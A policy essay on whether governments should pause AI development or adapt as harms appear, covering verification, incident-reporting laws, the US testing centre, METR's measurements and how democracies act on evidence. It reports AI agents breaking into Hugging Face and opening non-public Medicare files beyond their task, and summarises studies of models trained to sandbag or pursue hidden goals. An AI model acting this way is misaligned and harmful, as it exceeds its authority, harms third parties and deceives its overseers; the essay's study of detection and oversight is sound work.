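Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Checking what the chips are used for takes more preparation. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, concludes that with a serious effort, countries could probably verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years. A treaty signed sooner would have to rely on cruder checks.

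The government may not have those years. In *The scramble*, an essay on how the White House might respond to an AI emergency, the president has to make critical decisions before there is time to build an expert bureaucracy. This favours the simplest rules, since an auditor can check that a company has stopped training long before anyone knows how to estimate its monthly risk of catastrophe. A weak government can therefore start a pause more easily than it can run a more detailed system of limits.

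Ending a pause takes more skill than starting one. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for waiting until there is a scientific consensus that superintelligence would be safe, but someone has to gather the evidence and decide whether a consensus exists. METR could not even establish from benchmarks whether AI progress had doubled in speed. Establishing whether superintelligence would be safe is much harder, and researchers would have to do it without building the system. Without a government body that both sides trust to judge the answer, a pause could outlast the danger, or an impatient president could end it too soon.

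## The case for relying on existing law and adapting as harms appear

A government that would struggle to judge when to end a pause may do better not to start one. Opponents of early restrictions disagree about how dangerous AI is and what to do instead. Thierer trusts existing law. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for society to strengthen its defences. Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, accepts that the risks are serious but thinks campaigning for a pause makes useful safety laws harder to pass.

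### Innovation by default

Thierer's position is known as "permissionless innovation". As Winter and Bullock describe it, the government enforces existing laws and encourages voluntary standards, and developers otherwise need nobody's approval. For example, civil rights law applies to an employer whose hiring software discriminates, and consumer protection law applies to a company that lies about its chatbot. Regulators can recall a defective product whether or not it contains AI. Thierer would add new rules only when actual problems call for them. In a study for the R Street Institute (2023), he also gives professional and nongovernmental bodies an essential role in drawing attention to risks.

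Officials can enforce existing law without waiting for Congress to pass a bill. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, about four months after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. He called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

But lawsuits come after the damage, and the threat of one gives a company a financial reason to prevent only as much damage as it could pay for. A firm worth 1 trillion dollars can lose no more than that, even if its model does 10 trillion dollars of damage. A lawsuit also requires a defendant, and the police may never trace someone who attacks a hospital with a downloaded model. Liability therefore works better for common, moderate harms than for the rare, enormous ones that supporters of a pause fear.

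### Slow adoption and strong defences

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. Such technologies transform society slowly, because companies have to turn a new method into products and people then have to change how they work. For almost 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only after rearranging their buildings around production lines.

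Safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic, a hospital software company, built a sepsis prediction tool that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had made. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to stay cautious wherever mistakes are this serious.

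Slow adoption gives workers time to adjust, but it doesn't hold back criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026. To counter misuse, they rely on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. After internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, software makers paid people to report flaws, tested their programs automatically and got better at distributing fixes, while governments did not restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar help for schools, hospitals and power grids. To prevent biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic biology products and track dangerous materials. These measures would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

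Kapoor and Narayanan prefer this to restricting who can obtain powerful models, because restriction relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas the techniques for building AI are widely known and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. A government determined to keep dangerous abilities out of reach would have to license new models, then restrict open ones, and perhaps control where researchers could travel. If somebody then found a cheaper way to train models, the restrictions would fail, and a country that had neglected its other defences would be poorly protected. Kapoor and Narayanan do accept some milder steps, such as voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

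In the worked example, resilience would reduce the harm itself. If better defences halved it from 100 to 50, the weak government's cost of waiting at p = 0.3 would fall from 23.5 to 13. The government could spend up to 7 on those defences and still do no worse than with a permanent early measure, which costs 20. But resilience would not help against extinction, because nobody would be left to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor don't plan for that case. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent and expect humans to stay in control.

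Some of their proposals depend on their being right about this. Early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and more expertise in government would help however AI develops. But Narayanan and Kapoor would also promote competition, including through open releases of models, and they concede that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, but changing course would come too late for models that people had already downloaded.

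### The politics of asking for a pause

In March 2026, Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* responded to a bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would halt data centre construction. He thinks AI is developing under unusually lucky conditions. Developers already use about as much computing power as they can get, which limits sudden jumps in capability. Several private companies compete, and democracies control most of the supply chain. After a pause, the industry might regroup somewhere less favourable.

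He also argues that although Sanders has found sympathy for a pause on the populist right, including from the Republican senator Josh Hawley, this alliance puts off the moderates a bill needs to get 60 votes in the Senate. Earlier ideas that appealed to both the left and the populist right, such as capping credit card interest, have had little success.

Leicht is more worried about what would happen if the alliance won. People who care mainly about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies have bigger lobbies than people who fear a catastrophe, so they would settle the details. Politicians would want a victory before the presidential primaries, so they would probably pass a pause at home and leave the international treaty for later. In the meantime, chips, money and researchers would move abroad, and Americans would bear the losses from a pause that made nobody safer.

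Campaigners often reply that an extreme demand makes moderate ones look reasonable, but Leicht argues that this works only if some moderates want a milder version of the same thing. Moderate Democrats such as Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman instead attacked the data-centre bill within hours. He expects others to condemn the pause because doing so is an easy way to show that they are not against growth.

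This part of the argument looked weaker by the end of the year. Amodei had rejected a pause but called for a legal speed limit, which is close to the milder version that Leicht could not find in March. The Associated Press reported that some Republicans had also joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI down. Pause campaigners may not deserve the credit, since the summer's cyberattacks also alarmed people. Leicht's warning about a pause without a treaty holds up better because, by ChinaTalk's figures, China would soon catch up if only American companies stopped.

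Leicht wants new laws sooner than Thierer does. He would start with transparency, safety reporting, whistleblower protection and officials who can use the information. Independent assessors would then check whether companies keep their promises. Finally, lawmakers would write narrow rules for the failures that remain. The first two steps closely resemble Winter and Bullock's programme.

### Hanson's reading of history

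In *This Time Is Always Different*, the economist Robin Hanson writes that most big changes of the past few centuries were unprecedented in some way, and that opponents could always describe how they might lead to huge losses. He says opponents often blocked a change in one region, and that on average the region suffered for it. He therefore wants concrete reasons to expect AI to be unusually bad. He also says that nobody has seen a committee hold back a big change until it seemed good and then allow it, and that such committees typically block change indefinitely. Drug regulators are a partial exception, since they keep medicines off the market until trials are complete and then approve many of them, but they judge one product at a time.

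One reader of Hanson's essay objected that his evidence comes from regional bans. A country that banned a useful technology could watch its neighbours prosper and change its mind, but during a global pause no country would be left to show what everyone was missing. The objection also applies to adopting AI everywhere at once, because no country would remain without it for comparison, and a disaster might reach every country. Another reader pointed out that when opponents are right, they usually win and the change never happens, so the changes that did go ahead may make innovation look safer than it is. The essay gives no count of past cases that could settle this.

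### What happened to nuclear power

When readers asked for a technology that opponents had blocked indefinitely, Hanson named nuclear energy. One reader replied that the United States still operates 94 reactors, and Hanson answered that "the potential was vastly larger".

Nuclear power saves lives when it replaces coal. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that it had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. Germany decided to close its reactors early after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and coal plants made up much of the lost power. In a 2019 working paper, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the dirtier air killed about 1,100 more people a year.

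Neither estimate gives the death toll of safety regulation. Kharecha and Hansen estimated the lives saved by reactors that companies built, and the German study measured the effect of closing working reactors. To calculate that toll, one would need to know how many more reactors utilities would have built under lighter rules.

That depends on how much the rules added to the price. In a 2020 article in *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that more than half of the rise in the cost of American nuclear plants between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase. Regulation may also have caused some of the soft costs, since a rule that changes during construction can force crews to redo their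 work. A 2016 study of seven countries by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found that costs rose much less in many of them than in the United States. In South Korea, which repeatedly built similar reactors, costs fell.

Utilities had other reasons to stop building reactors. They began cancelling orders in the mid-1970s, before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast and high interest rates made long projects expensive. In later decades, cheap natural gas gave them an alternative.

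The German closures are therefore better evidence for Hanson's argument than the American decline, where regulation was one cause among several. They also show how a mistake made out of caution can stay hidden. People who fell ill from coal smoke could not know that a reactor would have spared them, so they had no reason to organise against the closures.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the federal policy closest to this approach. Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page agreement on 29 September 2026. President Biden had brokered similar voluntary commitments in 2023, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

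Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, particularly for dangers involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and to prevent the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team must check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator must assess it independently. Both report to an independent committee of the company's board, which must make sure any problems get fixed.

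Under the AI accord that Trump and industry leaders signed, the government does not check the companies itself. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so one company's auditor may apply a much weaker test than another's. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal regime, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. In a passage quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the signatories wrote only that it "may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology evolves.

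Existing law may also hinder cooperation on safety between the companies. They agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

Outside evaluators did gain access that autumn. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified. Anthropic had been building its system of outside evaluators since the previous year, so little of this access can be credited to the accord. But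 OpenAI mentioned the accord in November, when it signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether its safeguards would catch them, ITPro reports.

The companies and the administration's AI task force met on 3 December, just over two months after the signing, to set deadlines. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of December, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Four months from signing to the January deadline is fast compared with most legislation. But the accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline, and each company chooses its own auditor.

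### Who would notice, and who would respond

Adapting later works only if someone notices the harm and can respond. In 2019, Hanson expected concrete signs of trouble to appear before it was too late, according to *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*. The break-ins of 2026 partly support his view, since they revealed a danger without causing a catastrophe. He would accept modest use of liability to deter the worse outcomes.

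Narayanan and Kapoor propose more ways to notice harm, including duties to report accidents and legal protection for independent researchers. They also want research on how criminals use AI, because public incident databases rely on what journalists cover. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) shows why a government should watch for many kinds of harm. The harm that AI companions did to some users surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many had predicted did not happen.

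They say less about who would respond. In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan answers a question about society's readiness for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track". In May 2026, he and Kapoor sounded less sure. They wrote that decades of accumulating veto points had hobbled the American government, and that it had taken no concrete action even on transparency and audits, which people on both sides of the debate support. Resilience also needs more cooperation than restricting a few companies does. Congress has to fund it, agencies have to share information, and thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities have to improve their own defences. If the government is too slow to restrict a dangerous model in time, it may also be too slow to organise all this.

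The case for adapting therefore depends heavily on how much time there is. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow economic change had held up by the spring of 2026. Growth in the United States was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked vulnerable to automation. These figures measure adoption only indirectly, and national averages can hide losses among groups such as young workers. A better test would be to repeat an August 2024 survey, cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

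The events of 2026 gave stronger evidence against another of their assumptions, that risks come mainly from using AI rather than from developing it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in one of OpenAI's own tests, so slow adoption in hospitals and factories did nothing to stop them.

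## Will governments see the evidence in time?

Most evidence about frontier models starts inside the companies that build them. ETV Bharat reported that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged in November 2026 that this makes it hard for policymakers to tell how fast AI is advancing.

All four views of what to do depend on whether officials can find out in time what the companies know.

### What companies must report

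| Channel | What companies report | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations; serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Two weeks for a model; 2 to 15 days for an incident |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days for an incident; normally every three months for summaries |
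| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incidents | The Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| UK AI Security Institute | Whatever they agree to share | The institute | No legal deadline |
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | Whatever they agree to share | The centre | No legal deadline |

The AI Act requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds specific deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules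 on these models.

California's law has been in force since January 2026. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. But the definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that reads private files without hurting anyone may fall outside the law.

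The summaries of internal risks are more useful for early warning because they can cover models the public has never seen. However, the company writes the summary and decides which risks to assess. New York's law largely follows California's but sets a shorter deadline, and Illinois has its own measure, SB 315.

The deadlines for reporting incidents start when a company learns of an incident or decides that one has occurred. A company that doesn't look for incidents can therefore meet every deadline.

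### An American testing centre with three names

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) appears in earlier sections under its previous name, CAISI. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It had its present name by October 2026. CAISSI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Congress has not given it a permanent legal basis.

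CAISI sees models before the public does. In May 2026, it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced, unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. All five major American developers take part.

They do so voluntarily and could stop. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include testing for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The list mentions no power to demand a report or inspect a company. The centre is also supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is in tension with its task of finding that technology's dangers.

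CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Watney thinks CAISI needs $84 million. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff. ABC News calls the American centre "tiny" and says staff have been leaving.

The centre has also struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to take the job in April 2026. The administration pushed him out after four days. Tom's Hardware cites reports that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

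In October, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. ABC News reported in November that CAISSI officials had been told to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House will soften findings to please the industry. Others think the move could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, since the president could see test results sooner and also suppress them.

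By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. The company Scale AI did publish a test of chemistry risks in October through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), and NIST's website lists CAISSI guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing. But a lawmaker deciding how to vote on a pause needs to know how the newest models performed, and neither publication covers that.

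### Two incidents, day by day

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened (SBS News, September 2026; The Straits Times, October 2026).

The attack on Hugging Face became known much faster. It took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and moved to contain them.

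| Step | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Incident begins | 18 June | 11 July |
| Someone outside OpenAI reports an attack | No public report before OpenAI's notice | 16 July (day 5) |
| OpenAI learns that its agents were responsible | August (day 44 to 74) | 20 July (day 9) |
| Outsiders learn that OpenAI's agents were responsible | 10 September (day 84) | By late July |

METR published its own investigation of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began, according to METR's *Featured Research*. By then, people outside both companies could check OpenAI's account against a second one.

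The victims probably explain much of the difference. Hugging Face's business is running computer systems, and AFP reported that nearly 700 agents took part in the attack, so it was much easier to notice than a single agent opening some files on a government portal.

A stricter reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay in the Medicare case. OpenAI took at least 44 days to discover what its agent had done, and then between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. A 72-hour deadline starting from discovery would still have left Australia waiting 47 to 77 days. To speed up discovery, a law would have to make companies check their agents' activity logs regularly, or give someone else access to them. The reports would also need to reach the affected country, and the laws in the table send them to Brussels, California and New York rather than Canberra.

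Two cases are too few to show how long discovery usually takes. They also exclude incidents that nobody has found, which probably occurred where companies were looking least carefully.

### Tests that models outgrow

Even if a government learns of every incident promptly, it still needs to know what the next model will be able to do. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the time horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

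METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few left to find its upper limit. David Rein of METR said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts growth since 2024 at about tenfold a year. At that rate, the interval spans about 13 months of progress, so a regulator could not have told whether the model was ahead of the trend or behind it.

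In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Harder tasks would help, but they are expensive to make. Having five people attempt each of 20 tasks that take 40 hours would require 4,000 hours of skilled work, or about two years for one person. By the time the new tasks were ready, they might also be too easy for the latest models.

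The UK AI Security Institute had similar trouble with cyberattacks. It estimates the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that the institute cut its estimate from 8 months to 4.7 within three months, and that newer models then beat even the faster trend. Over a year, task length grows about 2.8 times at the first rate and nearly 6 times at the second. A ministry that had planned a year ahead using the first estimate would have prepared for models that could complete tasks about half as long as the second estimate predicted. Even with a doubling time of 4.7 months, task length grows by half during an 84-day delay like the one in the Medicare case.

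Measuring whether AI makes people more productive has become harder because so many people use it. METR has run experiments in which programmers do some tasks with AI and others without. In a second study, from August 2025, with 47 new developers, it found an effect of about 4%, too small to distinguish from zero. But METR (2026) warned in a February update that the true effect could be much larger. Programmers who rely most on AI are reluctant to join an experiment in which they may have to work without it, or they withhold the tasks where it helps most. METR concluded that it had to change the experiment's design.

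### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's November study of Anthropic avoided some of these problems because the company let METR see its internal data. METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything would soon slow it down. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined scores for unreleased models, computing power used in training, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

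METR's estimate that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before came from an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. Its overall judgement was that progress on well-specified tasks was around twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate depends heavily on the method of analysis and which models are included. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

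Anyone who watched only public releases could reasonably have thought that little had changed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that a technical document Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and that METR's figure was higher because it added newer, unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October, The Indian Express reports. Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, argues that the acceleration becomes visible only once internal models are counted.

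METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the contributions add up, Anthropic would now be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before if it had no help from AI. Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate of AI's effect in informal polls, where users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

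METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much more useful the models have become. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

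These doubts leave METR's estimate with a wide range, but they don't justify how long the public had to wait for it. METR dates the change in pace to October 2025. In the spring of 2026, Todd reviewed the public evidence in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and concluded that it was "too early to tell". METR published its estimate on 5 November, about 13 months after the change. On its central figure, Anthropic had by then made progress that would have taken roughly two years at the old rate.

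Anthropic's own reports did not close the gap. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey with too few people and questions that were too coarse. The August report covered events only up to 15 July, and thezvi remarks in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. METR later judged that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

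METR saw the internal data because Anthropic invited it, and even then the company withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Governments can compel disclosure. The AI Office can demand documents and access to models under the AI Act, and thezvi urges Congress to subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report of about 100 pages, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. But METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Officials who obtained the report would need to understand it well enough to form their own view, which is difficult for an office as small as CAISSI.

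### How well experts anticipate

Forecasts can underestimate AI progress, so governments may not be able to rely on them when measurements arrive late. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

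The institute found the same pattern in biology. It asked experts when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and the typical answer was after 2030. Later testing indicated that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched such a team. The experts had misjudged what AI could do at the time, or soon after, which is worse than an ordinary missed forecast. In 2026, the institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the typical expert still appeared to be substantially underestimating progress.

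Thezvi writes that specialists at METR also had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Energy forecasters made a similar mistake for many years. In 2009, the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency projected 244 by 2030, a figure the world passed in 2016. The agency's main scenarios kept showing solar installations levelling off while actual installations kept growing, partly because falling panel prices led to more orders, which lowered prices further. The agency did design those scenarios to show what would happen under existing policies, and governments later adopted new ones, but many readers used the scenarios as forecasts.

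Experts sometimes overestimate AI too. Before METR's first productivity experiment in 2025, economists and AI researchers predicted that AI would cut the time programmers needed by nearly 40%. The programmers took 19% longer with it. The missed forecasts above concern test scores and factory output, where progress built on itself, while the experiment tested whether a tool helped experienced people in familiar work. A government should therefore expect AI's capabilities to arrive sooner than experts forecast, but it shouldn't assume the same about AI's effects.

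In a 2025 review of its forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship between how accurate people had been on short-term questions and how likely they thought a long-term catastrophe was. So a legislator could not use the accuracy scores to choose between an official who puts the danger at 10% and one who puts it at 60%.

### How to find out

Much of this disagreement could be tested within a year or two if regulators published, for each incident, when it happened, when the company found out, and when officials were told. California has to publish anonymised summaries of the reports it receives, starting in 2027, but totals alone won't show where delays occur. If most incidents reached officials within two or three weeks of happening, the case for waiting would be much stronger. A series of delays like the one in Australia would support the view that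 governments will learn too late.

Regulators could easily count missed deadlines, but not incidents that companies never reported. They could estimate the number of unreported incidents by comparing company reports with incidents that victims, whistleblowers and journalists found independently. If these sources found ten incidents in a year and companies had reported five of them, that would suggest companies report about half of all incidents. The estimate assumes that the sources are equally likely to find reported and unreported incidents.

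Blind tests could show whether evaluators would recognise a dangerous model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes one that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute ran in 2025. One team trained some models to hide part of their ability, and another team tried to work out which ones but could not do so reliably. Tests that looked only at answers failed to catch models that convincingly imitated weaker ones, and methods that examined the models' internal workings raised false alarms.

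Access made a large difference in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, an experiment Anthropic published the same year. The company trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth failed, having been able only to send the model questions and read its answers. Four teams are too few to establish a success rate, but the result gives governments a reason to ask how much access their own evaluators get.

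CAISSI and its British counterpart could take the same kind of test every year, with an outside group preparing the models and publishing the results. They could also record a predicted score for each new model before testing it, which would show whether their forecasts are getting better. To test reporting channels, a company could stage a harmless break-in on a computer set aside for the purpose, without telling anyone on its security team, and measure how many days pass before a named official hears of it.

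## How fast do democracies act on evidence they have?

An official who has METR's full report, or the results of a CAISSI test in which a new model breaks out of its network, can still misread the evidence, fail to interest anyone else in it, or find that nobody has the power to act. Researchers have measured how governments respond to evidence, though mostly on small matters such as the wording of letters.

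### Mayors, cities and aid officials

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of evaluation studies, valued large studies more than small ones, and changed their beliefs when they heard the results. In the second, the researchers invited mayors to a session on sending taxpayers reminder letters, a cheap and effective policy. Columbia Business School reports that attending made a municipality 33% more likely to have adopted the letters 15 to 24 months later. That was an increase of about 10 percentage points, which implies a rise from roughly 30% to 40%.

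Some of these mayors had evidently lacked only the information. But about six in ten municipalities that attended still had no reminders a year or two later, although hardly anyone had a reason to oppose them.

American cities had better evidence than the Brazilian mayors because they had run the trials themselves. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials in which a national "nudge unit" had helped 30 cities test small changes to their letters and other messages. The cities adopted the tested change after only 27% of the trials. The strength of the results made little difference. Collins reports in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* that cities adopted 30% of the changes that had clearly worked and 25% of those that appeared to make things worse.

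Adoption depended most on whether the city already sent the message. Cities adopted 67% of the changes to existing messages but only 12% of the new messages. The pattern was the same for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send, so DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to inertia rather than cost. They also asked researchers and practitioners to predict the results, and both groups overestimated how much the evidence would affect adoption.

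Governments are therefore more likely to act on a finding if it can change something they already do. An agency that must revise its testing threshold every year can use a new result in the next revision, but a result that requires a new agency may take much longer to have an effect. This supports the use of triggers as well as Winter and Bullock's case for building the agency first.

Officials can also misread the evidence they receive. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, ran experiments with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain about development programmes than researchers, though they said they knew less about them. When participants saw study results, they changed their minds more in response to good news than bad, and paid little attention to confidence intervals.

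An official who ignored the wide interval around METR's estimate of 1.9 would conclude that Anthropic had narrowly missed its threshold of 2. It is harder to say how the preference for good news would affect AI policy. A test that reveals a danger is bad news for an official who hoped the technology was safe but may be welcome to one who has already proposed a ban.

None of these experiments involved a costly intervention. No industry lobbies against reminder letters, so governments may respond even less readily to evidence for a pause. But a frightening AI incident would get far more attention than a trial of a tax letter.

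### Years of little change, then a jump

In their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones attributed the uneven pace of policy change to limited political attention. Presidents and legislatures can deal with only a few issues at a time, so they leave the rest to specialised agencies, committees and interest groups, which mostly keep policy as it is. Evidence that a policy is failing builds up with little effect until a disaster or a new way of describing the problem brings it to national attention. Newcomers then get involved, and policy changes abruptly. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology.

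They later tested the idea on American federal spending since 1947. With colleagues, they divided the budget into roughly 60 categories and calculated how much each one changed from year to year after inflation. If officials weighed many independent signals every year and responded in proportion, the changes should roughly follow a bell curve. But a great many changes were tiny, fewer than expected were moderate, and far more than expected were enormous. The record of some 3,000 changes contains many that are more than four standard deviations from the average. On a bell curve, only about one change in 16,000 is that far from the average, so a record this size would probably contain none.

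In 2009, Jones, Baumgartner and others reported the same pattern in the budgets of other Western democracies, both presidential and parliamentary. An earlier study by Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen suggests why. They compared 15 sets of American data, from stock prices and election results to congressional activity and budgets, and found that the harder it was to reach a decision in an institution, the more its record consisted of long quiet periods and sudden jumps.

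The same resistance can produce both mistakes. Suppose a danger grows by one unit a year and the rules should tighten at the same rate. If nothing passes until the gap reaches five units, the rules are too loose for five years. If politicians then compete to look tough and tighten the rules by eight units, they overshoot by three, and the rules stay too strict for three years until the danger catches up.

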